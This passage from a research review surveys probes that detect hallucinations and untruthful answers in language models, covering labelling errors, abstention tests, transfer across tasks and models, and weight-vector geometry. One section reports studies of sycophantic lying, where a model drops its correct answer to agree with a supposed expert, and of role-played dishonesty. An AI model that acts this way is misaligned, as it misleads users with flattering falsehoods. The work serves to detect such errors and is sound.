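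The false positives are a bigger problem when invented entities are uncommon. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are invented. At the rates in the audit, Claude would label 161 of them as invented, along with 126 of the 800 correct ones. Only about 56% of the 287 entities labelled invented would really be invented.

This many mistakes should limit the score of even a perfect probe. A probe that separated truly invented entities from correct ones would rank the 161 above everything labelled supported, but it should rank the other 126 above those entities only about half the time. Its AUROC would be (161 + 0.5 × 126) / 287, or about 0.78, yet the LoRA probes score about 0.90.

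One possible explanation is that Claude flags correct entities less often in real answers than it did in the audit. Another is that more than 20% of the entities are invented. The probes may also have learned to predict which correct entities Claude rejects, such as obscure ones that are hard to find online, in which case part of their score reflects Claude's errors rather than hallucination. Obeso and colleagues think the audit is more likely to overstate Claude's accuracy than understate it, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

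Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, also labelled 224 answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Switching from the Sonnet labels to the Opus labels raised the AUROC of the 8B model's probe from 0.910 to 0.923 and that of the 70B model's probe from 0.933 to 0.941. The scores therefore depend little on which of the two Claude models does the labelling. But related models following the same instructions may well make the same mistakes, so this comparison is little help in estimating how often both are wrong.

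### Finding the entities as well as judging them

In the tests by Obeso and colleagues, the annotator has already marked the entities, and the probe only has to rank them. Entities would not be marked when the probe is in use, and a high score on an ordinary word would then be a false alarm.

Prasad and colleagues use two probes for these two tasks: one predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and the other uses the activations across an entity to estimate whether it is hallucinated. When given the entities Gemini had marked, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. When the two probes were used together on new answers, 88% of their flags were correct and they caught 61% of the hallucinations. These figures fell to 85% and 56% when the system also inserted corrections into the answer as the model wrote it.

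The probes probably missed some hallucinations because they had to find the entities, but the results do not show how many. The probes were also run on a version of Gemma that had been trained further since the probes were built. Prasad and colleagues also define hallucination more narrowly than Obeso and colleagues. They count only the 22.9% of entities that Gemini labelled "Not Supported", whereas Obeso and colleagues would also count the 11.6% labelled "Insufficient Information".

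A test can also include this task by labeling where each hallucination starts. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) gives every token one of three labels: outside a hallucination, at the beginning of one, or inside one. Its test sets include question-answering data from RAGTruth and answers from two small models. A detector then has to judge every token, including the ordinary words that an entity-only test leaves out.

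### Stopping the model before it gives a wrong answer

A probe that scores each token as it appears can interrupt the model. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using LoRA probes with the KL penalty. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped generating the answer and replied that it didn't know.

With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered 50.4% of the questions it attempted, up from 27.9%. But it attempted only 19.1% of the questions, down from 76.1%. The table converts the results for all five models into answers per 1,000 questions.

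| Model | Correct, no probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

For the 70B model, the probe removes 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too great for practical use, since people expect a system to be helpful as well as accurate. A higher threshold would keep more correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

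### False relations between real entities

False relations between real entities, such as the claim that Michael Faraday taught Ada Lovelace mathematics, are a problem for both the probes of Obeso and colleagues and the test. The annotator sometimes marks long spans that include these errors, which lets a probe learn from some of them. But the test cannot measure how many a probe misses, because the annotator marks them inconsistently.

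False relations also affect when a probe can detect an error. An invented date is wrong as soon as the model has written it, but in "Michael Faraday taught her mathematics", nothing is wrong until the model writes the words after the name, and a probe applied at the name cannot use those words.

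## Do truthfulness probes work on tasks they were not trained on?

A truthfulness probe can have an AUROC above 0.9 when its training and test questions come from the same dataset. But people ask chatbots about subjects as different as trivia, arithmetic and medicine, and nobody can collect labelled answers for every kind of question. A probe's usefulness in practice therefore depends heavily on how well it works on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

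Researchers disagree about how much transfer to expect. Some think a model has a single truth direction, so that the activations of true statements lie further along it than those of false ones, whatever the subject. A probe that found this direction on trivia would also work on arithmetic. Marks and Tegmark found support for this view when probes they trained on number comparisons correctly labelled Spanish translations as true or false. Others think true and false statements differ along unrelated directions in different tasks, such as recalling dates and adding numbers, so each task needs its own probe.

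A model's activations may contain a general truth direction, one that separates true from false across many tasks. A probe trained on one task may still miss it and instead learn patterns specific to its own dataset.

### Transfer between question-answering tasks

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on all ten. Of the 100 resulting scores, 90 measure transfer to a dataset the probe was not trained on. For each test dataset, they used the layer and token position that work best on that dataset. This favours the transferred probes, since someone with a new task and no labelled answers would not know which layer and position to use.

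Most of the scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct were above 0.5, and the other three models showed similar patterns. But these scores are not ordinary AUROCs. Each one is

score = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

Orgad and colleagues score each transferred probe by its AUROC or one minus its AUROC, whichever is higher, so that a probe that ranks answers backwards also counts as having found a signal. This score cannot fall below 0.5. For example, five probes with AUROCs of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 average 0.50, the same as guessing, but their scores are 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, which average 0.56. Scores slightly above 0.5 are therefore weak evidence of transfer. A backwards probe is also no use on a new task without labelled answers to show that it needs reversing.

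Orgad and colleagues then compared the transferred probes with a detector that needs no training, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. Its AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct is 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.77 on HotpotQA and 0.87 on film reviews. When they subtracted its AUROC from the probes', most of the apparent transfer disappeared. Most of the remaining transfer was between tasks that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film-role questions, which all require recalling facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which require common sense. Orgad and colleagues also found some transfer from TriviaQA to Math, which they could not explain.

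Comparison with the logit baseline makes the transfer among common-sense tasks look stronger than it is. The baseline is close to guessing on all three tasks (0.53 on Winobias, 0.48 on Winogrande and 0.54 on NLI), while a transferred probe's AUROC is subtracted from 1 if it falls below 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.40 on Winogrande would therefore score 0.60 and appear to beat the baseline comfortably.

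Subtracting the baseline is a good way to find out whether a transferred probe is worth using, but it provides weaker evidence about whether a general truth direction exists. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the transferred probes were probably picking up information already available in the logits. However, a difference of zero would also be consistent with a real truth direction, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch different errors, and a truth direction might well be correlated with the model's confidence.

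*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar grid for seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA, SQuAD, the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and two sets of mathematics problems, SVAMP and GSM8K. Three models with up to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and a language model judged their answers against reference answers. Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's datasets, but there was little transfer to or from the biomedical and mathematical questions. Semantic entropy probes transfer better than accuracy probes, but they have only been tested on transfer between sets of factual questions, which is easier.

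### Training on many tasks

Training a probe on many datasets might force it to rely on what the datasets share. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. They supplied the responses instead of having the probed model write them. The wrong responses came from multiple-choice options, correct texts with details swapped, or GPT models told to write convincing falsehoods.

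They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on eight other datasets, which covered short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. They then trained new probes on 41 datasets, none of which involved those three types of task, and tested them on the same eight. The table gives the accuracy for Llama-2-7B-chat. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Method | TruthfulQA only, tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA only, tested on eight others | 41 datasets, tested on the same eight |
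|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference-of-averages probe | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
| Asking the model, with a few examples | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Retraining the whole model as a judge | 79.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% |

The probes trained only on TruthfulQA did worse on the other datasets than asking the model directly. Some of the drop may come from a threshold that suits TruthfulQA but not the other datasets. Training on 41 datasets raised the logistic regression probe's accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy reached 79.1% when Liu and colleagues also included training examples from the eight test datasets, so training only on other tasks gave about 60% of the gain possible with those examples.

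The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The probes' lead over the alternatives depended on the model. On Mistral-7B, the better probe was 77.1% accurate, compared with 64.3% for the best method that used only the model's output. On Llama-2-13B-chat, the lead was about one point (73.9% against 72.7%).

A small calculation illustrates why more tasks can help when more examples do not. Suppose activations vary randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. On every task, correct and incorrect answers differ on average by 1 along a shared direction and by 3 along a direction specific to that task. A difference-of-averages probe trained on one task gives a weight of 1 to the shared direction and 3 to the task's own direction, and extra examples from that task would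 not change these weights. The probe's AUROC is 0.99 on that task but only 0.59 on a new one, where the training task's own direction adds only noise. Training on 14 tasks keeps the weight on the shared direction at 1 but cuts the weight on each specific direction to 3/14. The AUROC on a new task is then 0.71, close to the 0.76 that the shared direction alone would give.

Azizian and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained a probe on six of their seven datasets and tested it on the seventh. It performed substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh dataset itself. They also searched for the weighted combination of the other six tasks' probes that best fitted the seventh task's labels. This combination also performed worse, so the best direction for the seventh task was not simply a combination of the other six.

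Azizian and colleagues then tried a mixture of probes, made up of 16 small neural networks and a gate that learns which of them to use for each activation. The mixture can use different probes for different tasks, but it performed only about as well as a linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when they chose its settings using results on the test task. A more flexible probe does not seem to make up for a lack of training examples from the test task.

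These papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues emphasise how much a broadly trained probe outperforms simpler methods, while Azizian and colleagues emphasise how much worse such a probe does than one trained for the task. Liu and colleagues also had more than twice as many types of task to train on.

The threshold for accepting an answer can also work poorly on a new task. Azizian and colleagues tried to limit a probe to accepting at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task it had not been trained on. With the default threshold, probes accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. Conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using labelled answers from the familiar tasks, lowered the average to 25%, but the rate was still at least 47% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious version designed for several tasks lowered the average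 to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 52% at the default threshold.

### Changing the form of a statement

A less demanding kind of transfer keeps the facts the same and changes how the text presents them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-2-13B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and five with Llama-3.1-70B. They succeeded on all six only with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe mattered little on the more capable models, so the failures seem to depend more on the language model than on the probe.

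Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for simple affirmative and negated statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They did better with "and" on three topics: animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations.

The same probes transferred to question answering. Bao and colleagues paired each question in the multiple-choice test MMLU with its correct answer and with one incorrect answer. On these pairs, probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on other MMLU questions. This is hard to explain if every task has its own truth direction. The reason may be that simple statements are cleaner training data. The model's activations probably encode that a salmon is a fish, which matches the label, but they may not encode the right answers to many MMLU questions.

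Their TriviaQA test used the model's own responses. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. Out of every 1,000 answers, it rejected about 159 of the 447 wrong ones and 39 of the 553 correct ones, a recall of 35% at a false positive rate of 7%. The probe's training data contained no questions. The result is useful, but the probe still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

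Probes also do worse when the text is misspelled or oddly phrased. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements without changing their meaning. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the experiment tests whether probes can still find information about truth after the text changes, not whether a probe trained on one version works on another.

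Haller and colleagues tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's true-false statements, then altered the statements to make them less familiar to the model, as measured by perplexity. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 with the original wording, but these fell as perplexity rose. The study reported the slope of this decline, where 0 means that the alterations had no effect.

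| Model | Linear probe, true-false statements | Small neural network, true-false statements | Small neural network, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.46 | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | −0.98 | −1.53 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | −0.69 | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 0.00 | −0.07 | +0.29 |

The slopes are best used for comparing conditions. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1. The decline was not universal, since the Gemma slopes on MMLU are within one standard error of zero. Using a larger Llama model did not reduce the decline. Neither did restricting the test to MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, where the slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on all MMLU questions. Some of the loss may occur because Haller and colleagues chose the best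 layer using the original wording and kept it for the altered versions.

In this experiment, a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for negated statements separated true from false about as well as one trained on the originals. In Bao and colleagues' tests, however, probes trained on the same model's activations for affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for two of the six topics. The activations apparently contained information about truth for both versions, but a probe trained on one version did not always learn a direction that worked on the other. Typos appear to be a different problem, since even a probe trained on misspelled text did worse.

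### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides of the dispute are partly right. In their view, a model's activations contain some truth directions that work on every kind of statement, some that work on only one kind, and many in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using a dataset called FLEED that covers five kinds of truth:

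- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the question is whether an action is wrong

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four, half of them false, and the 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset. All the responses were supplied. For most claims, the prompt asked for a fact and the claim appeared as the model's reply.

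Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four kinds. For instance, a probe trained on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. These scores may be slightly too high, since Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type that transferred best among these same datasets. The claims are also basic and well known, so they do not test how well a probe recognises mistakes the model itself would make.

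The probes failed to transfer to two further datasets, which involve lying. The first covers sycophancy, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, then repeated them with an introduction from a supposed expert, such as a Berkeley mathematics PhD, who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, which happened in 8.5% of cases, they labelled its response a lie. For comparison, they used cases where the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

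In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. Since the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. Transfer in the opposite direction also failed. The probe trained on sycophantic answers had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional claims, and the probe trained on reversed expectations averaged about 0.28 across the five kinds of truth.

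The probe with an AUROC of 0.28 may still have partly learned to recognise literal truth. Its training labels treated true statements as lies, so such a probe would rank ordinary statements backwards. With its output reversed, it would score 0.72, which would have counted as a successful transfer under the scoring rule of Orgad and colleagues.

The score of 0.55 on reversed expectations suggests that the probes did not consistently detect either literal truth or whether the model was defying the user's expectation. A probe that detected only literal truth should score close to 0 on these statements, and one that detected defiance of the user's expectation should score close to 1. This failure matters less for detecting hallucinations than for detecting lies, because a true statement is not a hallucination even if the user asked for a false one.

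The sycophancy result matters more for hallucinations, because a model that changes a correct answer to agree with a user has produced an error. The probes did no better when Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Chat training may partly explain the poor results. In a comparison without the ethical statements, probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers from the base version of the 70B Llama model, but only 0.62 on those from its chat version. For the 8B model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. The Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when stronger regularisation kept the probes' weights small.

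Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It scored well on every domain, including sycophancy and reversed expectations, and roughly matched the best probe for each. A single linear direction therefore worked on all the datasets, although training on one dataset at a time had not found it.

### Does a low cosine mean that probes are unrelated?

Azizian and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of probes' weight vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, or "orthogonal" as the paper's title puts it. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a cosine above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

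Some of these pairs are only loosely "orthogonal". A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries, as in the main model, would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so probes with a cosine of 0.4 would be far more similar than expected by chance.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, whose training sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their nonzero weights. Two sparse probes could still detect the same thing using different entries of an activation, because when several entries carry similar information, this kind of training tends to give only one of them a nonzero weight.

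Ying and colleagues raise a more basic objection to comparing weight vectors, which is that the ordinary cosine treats every direction in the activations as equally important. In their data, almost all of the variation lies along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Weights on the other dimensions barely affect a probe's scores, but they still count in the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

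cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each dimension, and its other entries show how pairs of dimensions vary together.

Take two probes with weights a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Now suppose that the first dimension of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. Then

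aᵀΣb = 100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1) = 99

aᵀΣa = bᵀΣb = 100 + 1 = 101

The Mahalanobis cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the probes rank nearly all activations in the same order even though their weight vectors are perpendicular. For example, relative to the average, an activation of (10, 1) scores 11 on one probe and 9 on the other, while (−10, 1) scores −9 and −11.

Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. (R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line accounts for.) In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the R² was always at least 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine but fell as low as 0.01 for the ordinary cosine.

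The strength of this relationship is less surprising than it seems, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes comes from the test domain and separates true from false almost perfectly there, so a transferred probe whose scores closely follow that probe's scores will also do well. The measure also cannot predict transfer to a task that has no labels, because it requires a probe trained on that task. Someone with those labels could measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly.

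The Mahalanobis cosine weakens part of the orthogonality argument, because a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes detect different things. The angles reported by Azizian and colleagues therefore do not establish that each task has a separate truth direction. But they also found, independently of any cosine, that probes trained on trivia did poorly on mathematics and that probes trained on six tasks did poorly on the seventh. If the relationship found by Ying and colleagues holds for those datasets, the pairs that failed to transfer should also have low Mahalanobis cosines.

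### A shared direction or a sum of separate ones?

The success of joint training shows that one direction can work on many tasks. This may be because the tasks share a signal, or because the joint probe adds up separate signals.

Suppose that correct and incorrect answers differ by two standard deviations along one dimension for trivia, and by the same amount along another dimension for arithmetic. Each dimension is noise for the other task. A trivia probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.92 on trivia and 0.50 on arithmetic, and an arithmetic probe with weights (0, 1) has the reverse. A joint probe with weights (1, 1) scores 0.84 on both. It works on both training tasks even though they share no signal, and it would perform at chance on a third task whose signal lay along another dimension.

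Azizian and colleagues' results resemble this example. A single linear probe trained on all seven of their datasets did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, and about as well as a probe made by adding the separate probes' weight vectors. They take this as further evidence of orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other when added. But vectors that point in similar directions reinforce each other when added, so addition could work well for similar probes too.

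Ying and colleagues have more direct evidence of shared signals. They removed the directions in the activations that predicted one of the five kinds of truth, then trained new probes on what remained. These probes still worked almost perfectly on the kinds of truth they were trained on, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. Removing the directions should have damaged every probe if all the domains shared only a single direction, and should not have affected transfer among the other domains if they shared nothing. Their analysis of the pattern suggests that most truth directions are shared by between three and six domains.

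They also separated general directions from domain-specific ones by repeatedly training a probe and deleting its direction from the activations before training the next. They found five perpendicular directions that worked across all the domains, the first with an accuracy between 85% and 100%, depending on the domain. After deleting these general directions, they could still find others that worked well on one domain but were close to chance on most of the rest.

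The model itself may nevertheless make little use of the general directions. When Ying and colleagues added a general direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one fell by about 7% on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions raised these odds, by about 5% on average. One explanation that Ying and colleagues offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. Such a sum could still detect errors, as the example with trivia and arithmetic shows.

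Testing a probe on a task left out of training is the best way to tell whether it has learned a signal shared across tasks or a combination of task-specific signals, because only a shared signal should help on a new task. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from Liu and colleagues, whose broadly trained probes were about 70% accurate on unfamiliar types of task, compared with 50% for guessing and 79% for a probe also trained on the test datasets. This suggests that the tasks share a signal, but that much of a probe's accuracy is still specific to its task. The researchers supplied the responses instead of having the model generate them, so accuracy could be different on a model's own mistakes.

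## Do long-text probes carry over to new domains, short answers and other models?

Token-level probes score details inside long answers, and labelling those details costs about $0.70 per answer. It would therefore help if one labelled dataset could be reused for other subjects, text lengths and language models. Obeso and colleagues tested all three kinds of reuse.

### Medical answers and mathematics

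Two of their test sets were not used in training. One of these, HealthBench, contains 5,000 conversations in which a member of the public or a health professional asks a model for help. Obeso and colleagues removed multi-turn and non-English conversations and those that led to explicit refusals, then tested each Llama model on 1,500 of the rest. Claude labelled the entities, as it had for the training data.

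The other test set is 500 mathematics problems from MATH. A language model judged whether each final answer was right. Since the solutions have no entities to score, each solution gets the highest score of any token in it.

The table gives AUROC, with recall at 10% false positives in brackets.

| Detector | HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH, Llama-3.3-70B |
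|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.651 (20%) | 0.645 (24%) | 0.714 (16%) | 0.780 (43%) |
| Token entropy | 0.665 (25%) | 0.647 (24%) | 0.782 (45%) | 0.689 (32%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.654 (24%) | 0.604 (26%) | 0.852 (58%) | 0.793 (40%) |
| Linear probe | 0.856 (58%) | 0.873 (65%) | 0.845 (57%) | 0.864 (69%) |
| LoRA probe | 0.896 (68%) | 0.906 (71%) | 0.885 (69%) | 0.875 (65%) |

On HealthBench, the linear probe for the 70B model scores 0.87, while no output-based detector scores above 0.65. The probes' scores are within 0.01 of their LongFact scores, but the output-based detectors score 0.06 to 0.11 lower than they did on LongFact.

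HealthBench differs from the probes' training data mainly in how people asked their questions. The topics that Claude listed for LongFact++ included medicine, so the training answers already contained medical facts. Claude also labelled both collections, so a probe that had learned Claude's labelling habits would benefit on both.

The test also covers only some of the errors that matter in medicine. In one answer about a woman with mania after childbirth, Llama-3.3-70B described lithium as generally compatible with breastfeeding, which overstates its safety. Lithium is a standard treatment for mania, so the sentence contains no invented entity. A probe could have a high AUROC on HealthBench and still miss advice like this.

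MATH is further from the training data, and the linear probes score 0.845 and 0.864 on it. Semantic entropy does slightly better than the linear probe on the 8B model (0.852 against 0.845), but the gap is too small to mean much on 500 problems. Semantic entropy is well suited to mathematics because software can compare the sampled solutions' final answers, but it requires ten extra solutions per problem.

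Scoring a solution by its highest token score tends to give longer solutions higher scores. Suppose each token has an independent 0.2% chance of getting a high score by accident. A 200-token solution then has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and a 600-token solution has a 70% chance. If models write longer solutions to harder problems, the probe could do fairly well just because of length. Obeso and colleagues do not report how well length alone would do, but they use the same rule for perplexity and token entropy. The linear probes beat those by 0.06 to 0.18, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

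The MATH scores are also some evidence that the probe doesn't give high scores at random to words outside entities. The entity tests ignore those words, as does the probe's loss late in training. On MATH every token counts, so random high scores would hurt the probe's results.

Obeso and colleagues' probes detect wrong mathematical answers on MATH. The researchers conclude that the probes generalise beyond entities, since they were "trained only to detect hallucinated entities". But about 3,000 of the roughly 25,000 training examples were short TriviaQA answers labelled as right or wrong, so the probes were also trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is the task on MATH. Orgad and colleagues had already found some unexplained transfer from TriviaQA to arithmetic problems.

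This weakens the claim but doesn't refute it, because the TriviaQA labels were still on entities and none of the training prompts were mathematics problems. Testing a probe trained only on long answers would show how much the TriviaQA data helped. Obeso and colleagues trained such probes for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral but report no MATH scores for them.

### Between long and short text

Another experiment separated long and short training data, using linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Some probes trained only on long LongFact-style answers and others only on short TriviaQA answers. The experiment varied the number of training examples and repeated each setting three times.

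On TriviaQA, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on TriviaQA itself. The gap was larger on long answers, where probes trained on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 below those trained on long text. Adding more trivia examples improved them but did not close the gap. This is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in the data and not to the limits of a linear probe. They expect LoRA probes to behave in the same way, but they did not check. The experiment does show that the gap persists at every training-set size they tried. It does not show what causes it, and there are several plausible reasons:

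- Long answers contain the names, dates and places that trivia answers consist of, so training on long text partly covers short answers. Trivia answers contain no lists of references or details that build on earlier sentences.
- A trivia probe can succeed by recognising questions that the model can't answer. Inside a biography, right and wrong details share the same prompt, so this is much less useful.
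- An equal number of examples is not an equal number of labels. A trivia answer has one labelled entity, whereas Prasad and colleagues found about 65 in an average long answer from Gemma-3-12B.
- Claude labelled both the long training answers and the long test answers. Probes trained on TriviaQA had no chance to learn which entities Claude tends to reject.

Some of these explanations would be easy to test. Training on one randomly chosen entity from each long answer would equalise the number of labels, and having people relabel part of the long test set would remove any advantage a probe gets from being fitted to Claude's labelling habits.

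Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also conclude that long and short text differ. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, they found that signals such as output probability and entropy could not reliably separate correct claims from incorrect ones in long answers. This agrees with the weak results of output-based methods on LongFact and HealthBench, but does not show that trained probes must fail on long answers.

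### Text written by other models

To test transfer across models, Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then used every probe to score the answers of all five. Scoring another model's text requires an extra forward pass through the probed model, so the detector's added compute is no longer negligible.

AUROC on other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score. Probes attached to larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text. Part of this advantage may come from the LoRA settings, because the same settings add more trainable weights to a larger model. The amount of training data may also matter, since the standard set-up used 8,000 long answers from each Llama model but 2,000 from each of the other three.

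All the probes did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text contains facts a smaller model hasn't learned, so a probe on the smaller model can't distinguish them from fabricated claims. If so, a probe on an old 8-billion-parameter model would probably do poorly on text from the best models of late 2026.

A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. A developer with a new model may therefore be able to reuse existing annotations.

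The *Simple Factuality Probes* of Han, Band and colleagues give each claim in a long answer a single score, so they can cover a false relation between two real people, which an entity label may miss. These probes also worked on text from models outside the training data, using activations from a smaller open model run on that text. Transfer between models therefore does not seem to depend on labelling entities.

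### Is the probe judging the text?

A probe attached to Mistral has no access to Llama's activations. If it works nearly as well on Llama's text, it may be evaluating the text rather than detecting the writing model's uncertainty, which is what people often say hallucination probes do.

The two are harder to separate than this suggests. Given the same prompt, a model computes the same activations for a text whether it is writing or reading it. Suppose Llama writes that Ada Lovelace published her notes in 1848, and Mistral reads the sentence. Just before the date, Mistral's activations reflect how probable it finds each year. If they clearly favor 1843, then 1848 conflicts with Mistral's prediction. If they favor no particular year, Mistral has no basis for an exact date. A probe could flag "1848" in either case without any information about Llama's uncertainty. It could also rely on wording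 alone, for example by flagging very precise details about obscure people.

Mistral's uncertainty could predict Llama's mistakes well because models tend to get the same questions wrong, as Ashuach and colleagues found. They also cite 2025 work in which a predictor trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes made for individual models.

The cross-model scores of Obeso and colleagues do not show which of these explanations is right. A better test would use only entities on which two models differ, such as dates that Llama gets wrong and Mistral would get right. If Llama's probe were better at finding those errors, it would be detecting something specific to Llama. If Mistral's probe were better, the likely reason would be that Mistral has learned the right dates.

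Work on short answers suggests that detection depends on the detecting model's knowledge. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tests detectors on TriviaQA answers using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The size of the detecting model mattered more than whether that model had written the answer. Smaller detecting models generally did worse on answers from stronger models, as in the long-text results.

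Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied responses that a model had misjudged. Directions computed from correctness labels often ranked wrong responses that the model judged correct above correct responses that it judged wrong. Lu then estimated separate directions for the model's judgement and for actual correctness, and tested whether each transferred between mathematical reasoning and factual recall. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the judgement direction always scored above chance after transfer, and the correctness direction always scored below chance.

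If the same is true of long text, a probe on a reading model mostly detects whether that model would accept the text as true. A probe on a second model might therefore catch a mistake that the writing model made with high confidence, which the writing model's own probe would tend to miss. But the second model's probe would miss any misconception that the two models share.

### Observers that compare an answer with its source

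Two studies from October 2026 build detectors that use a separate observer model. *Grounding Probes* does this for retrieval-augmented generation, where the model must answer from supplied documents. The observer reads the documents, the question and the finished response. The probe averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the response's tokens, reduces this average to 512 numbers, and applies logistic regression. It gives the whole response one score, so it does not show where an error is.

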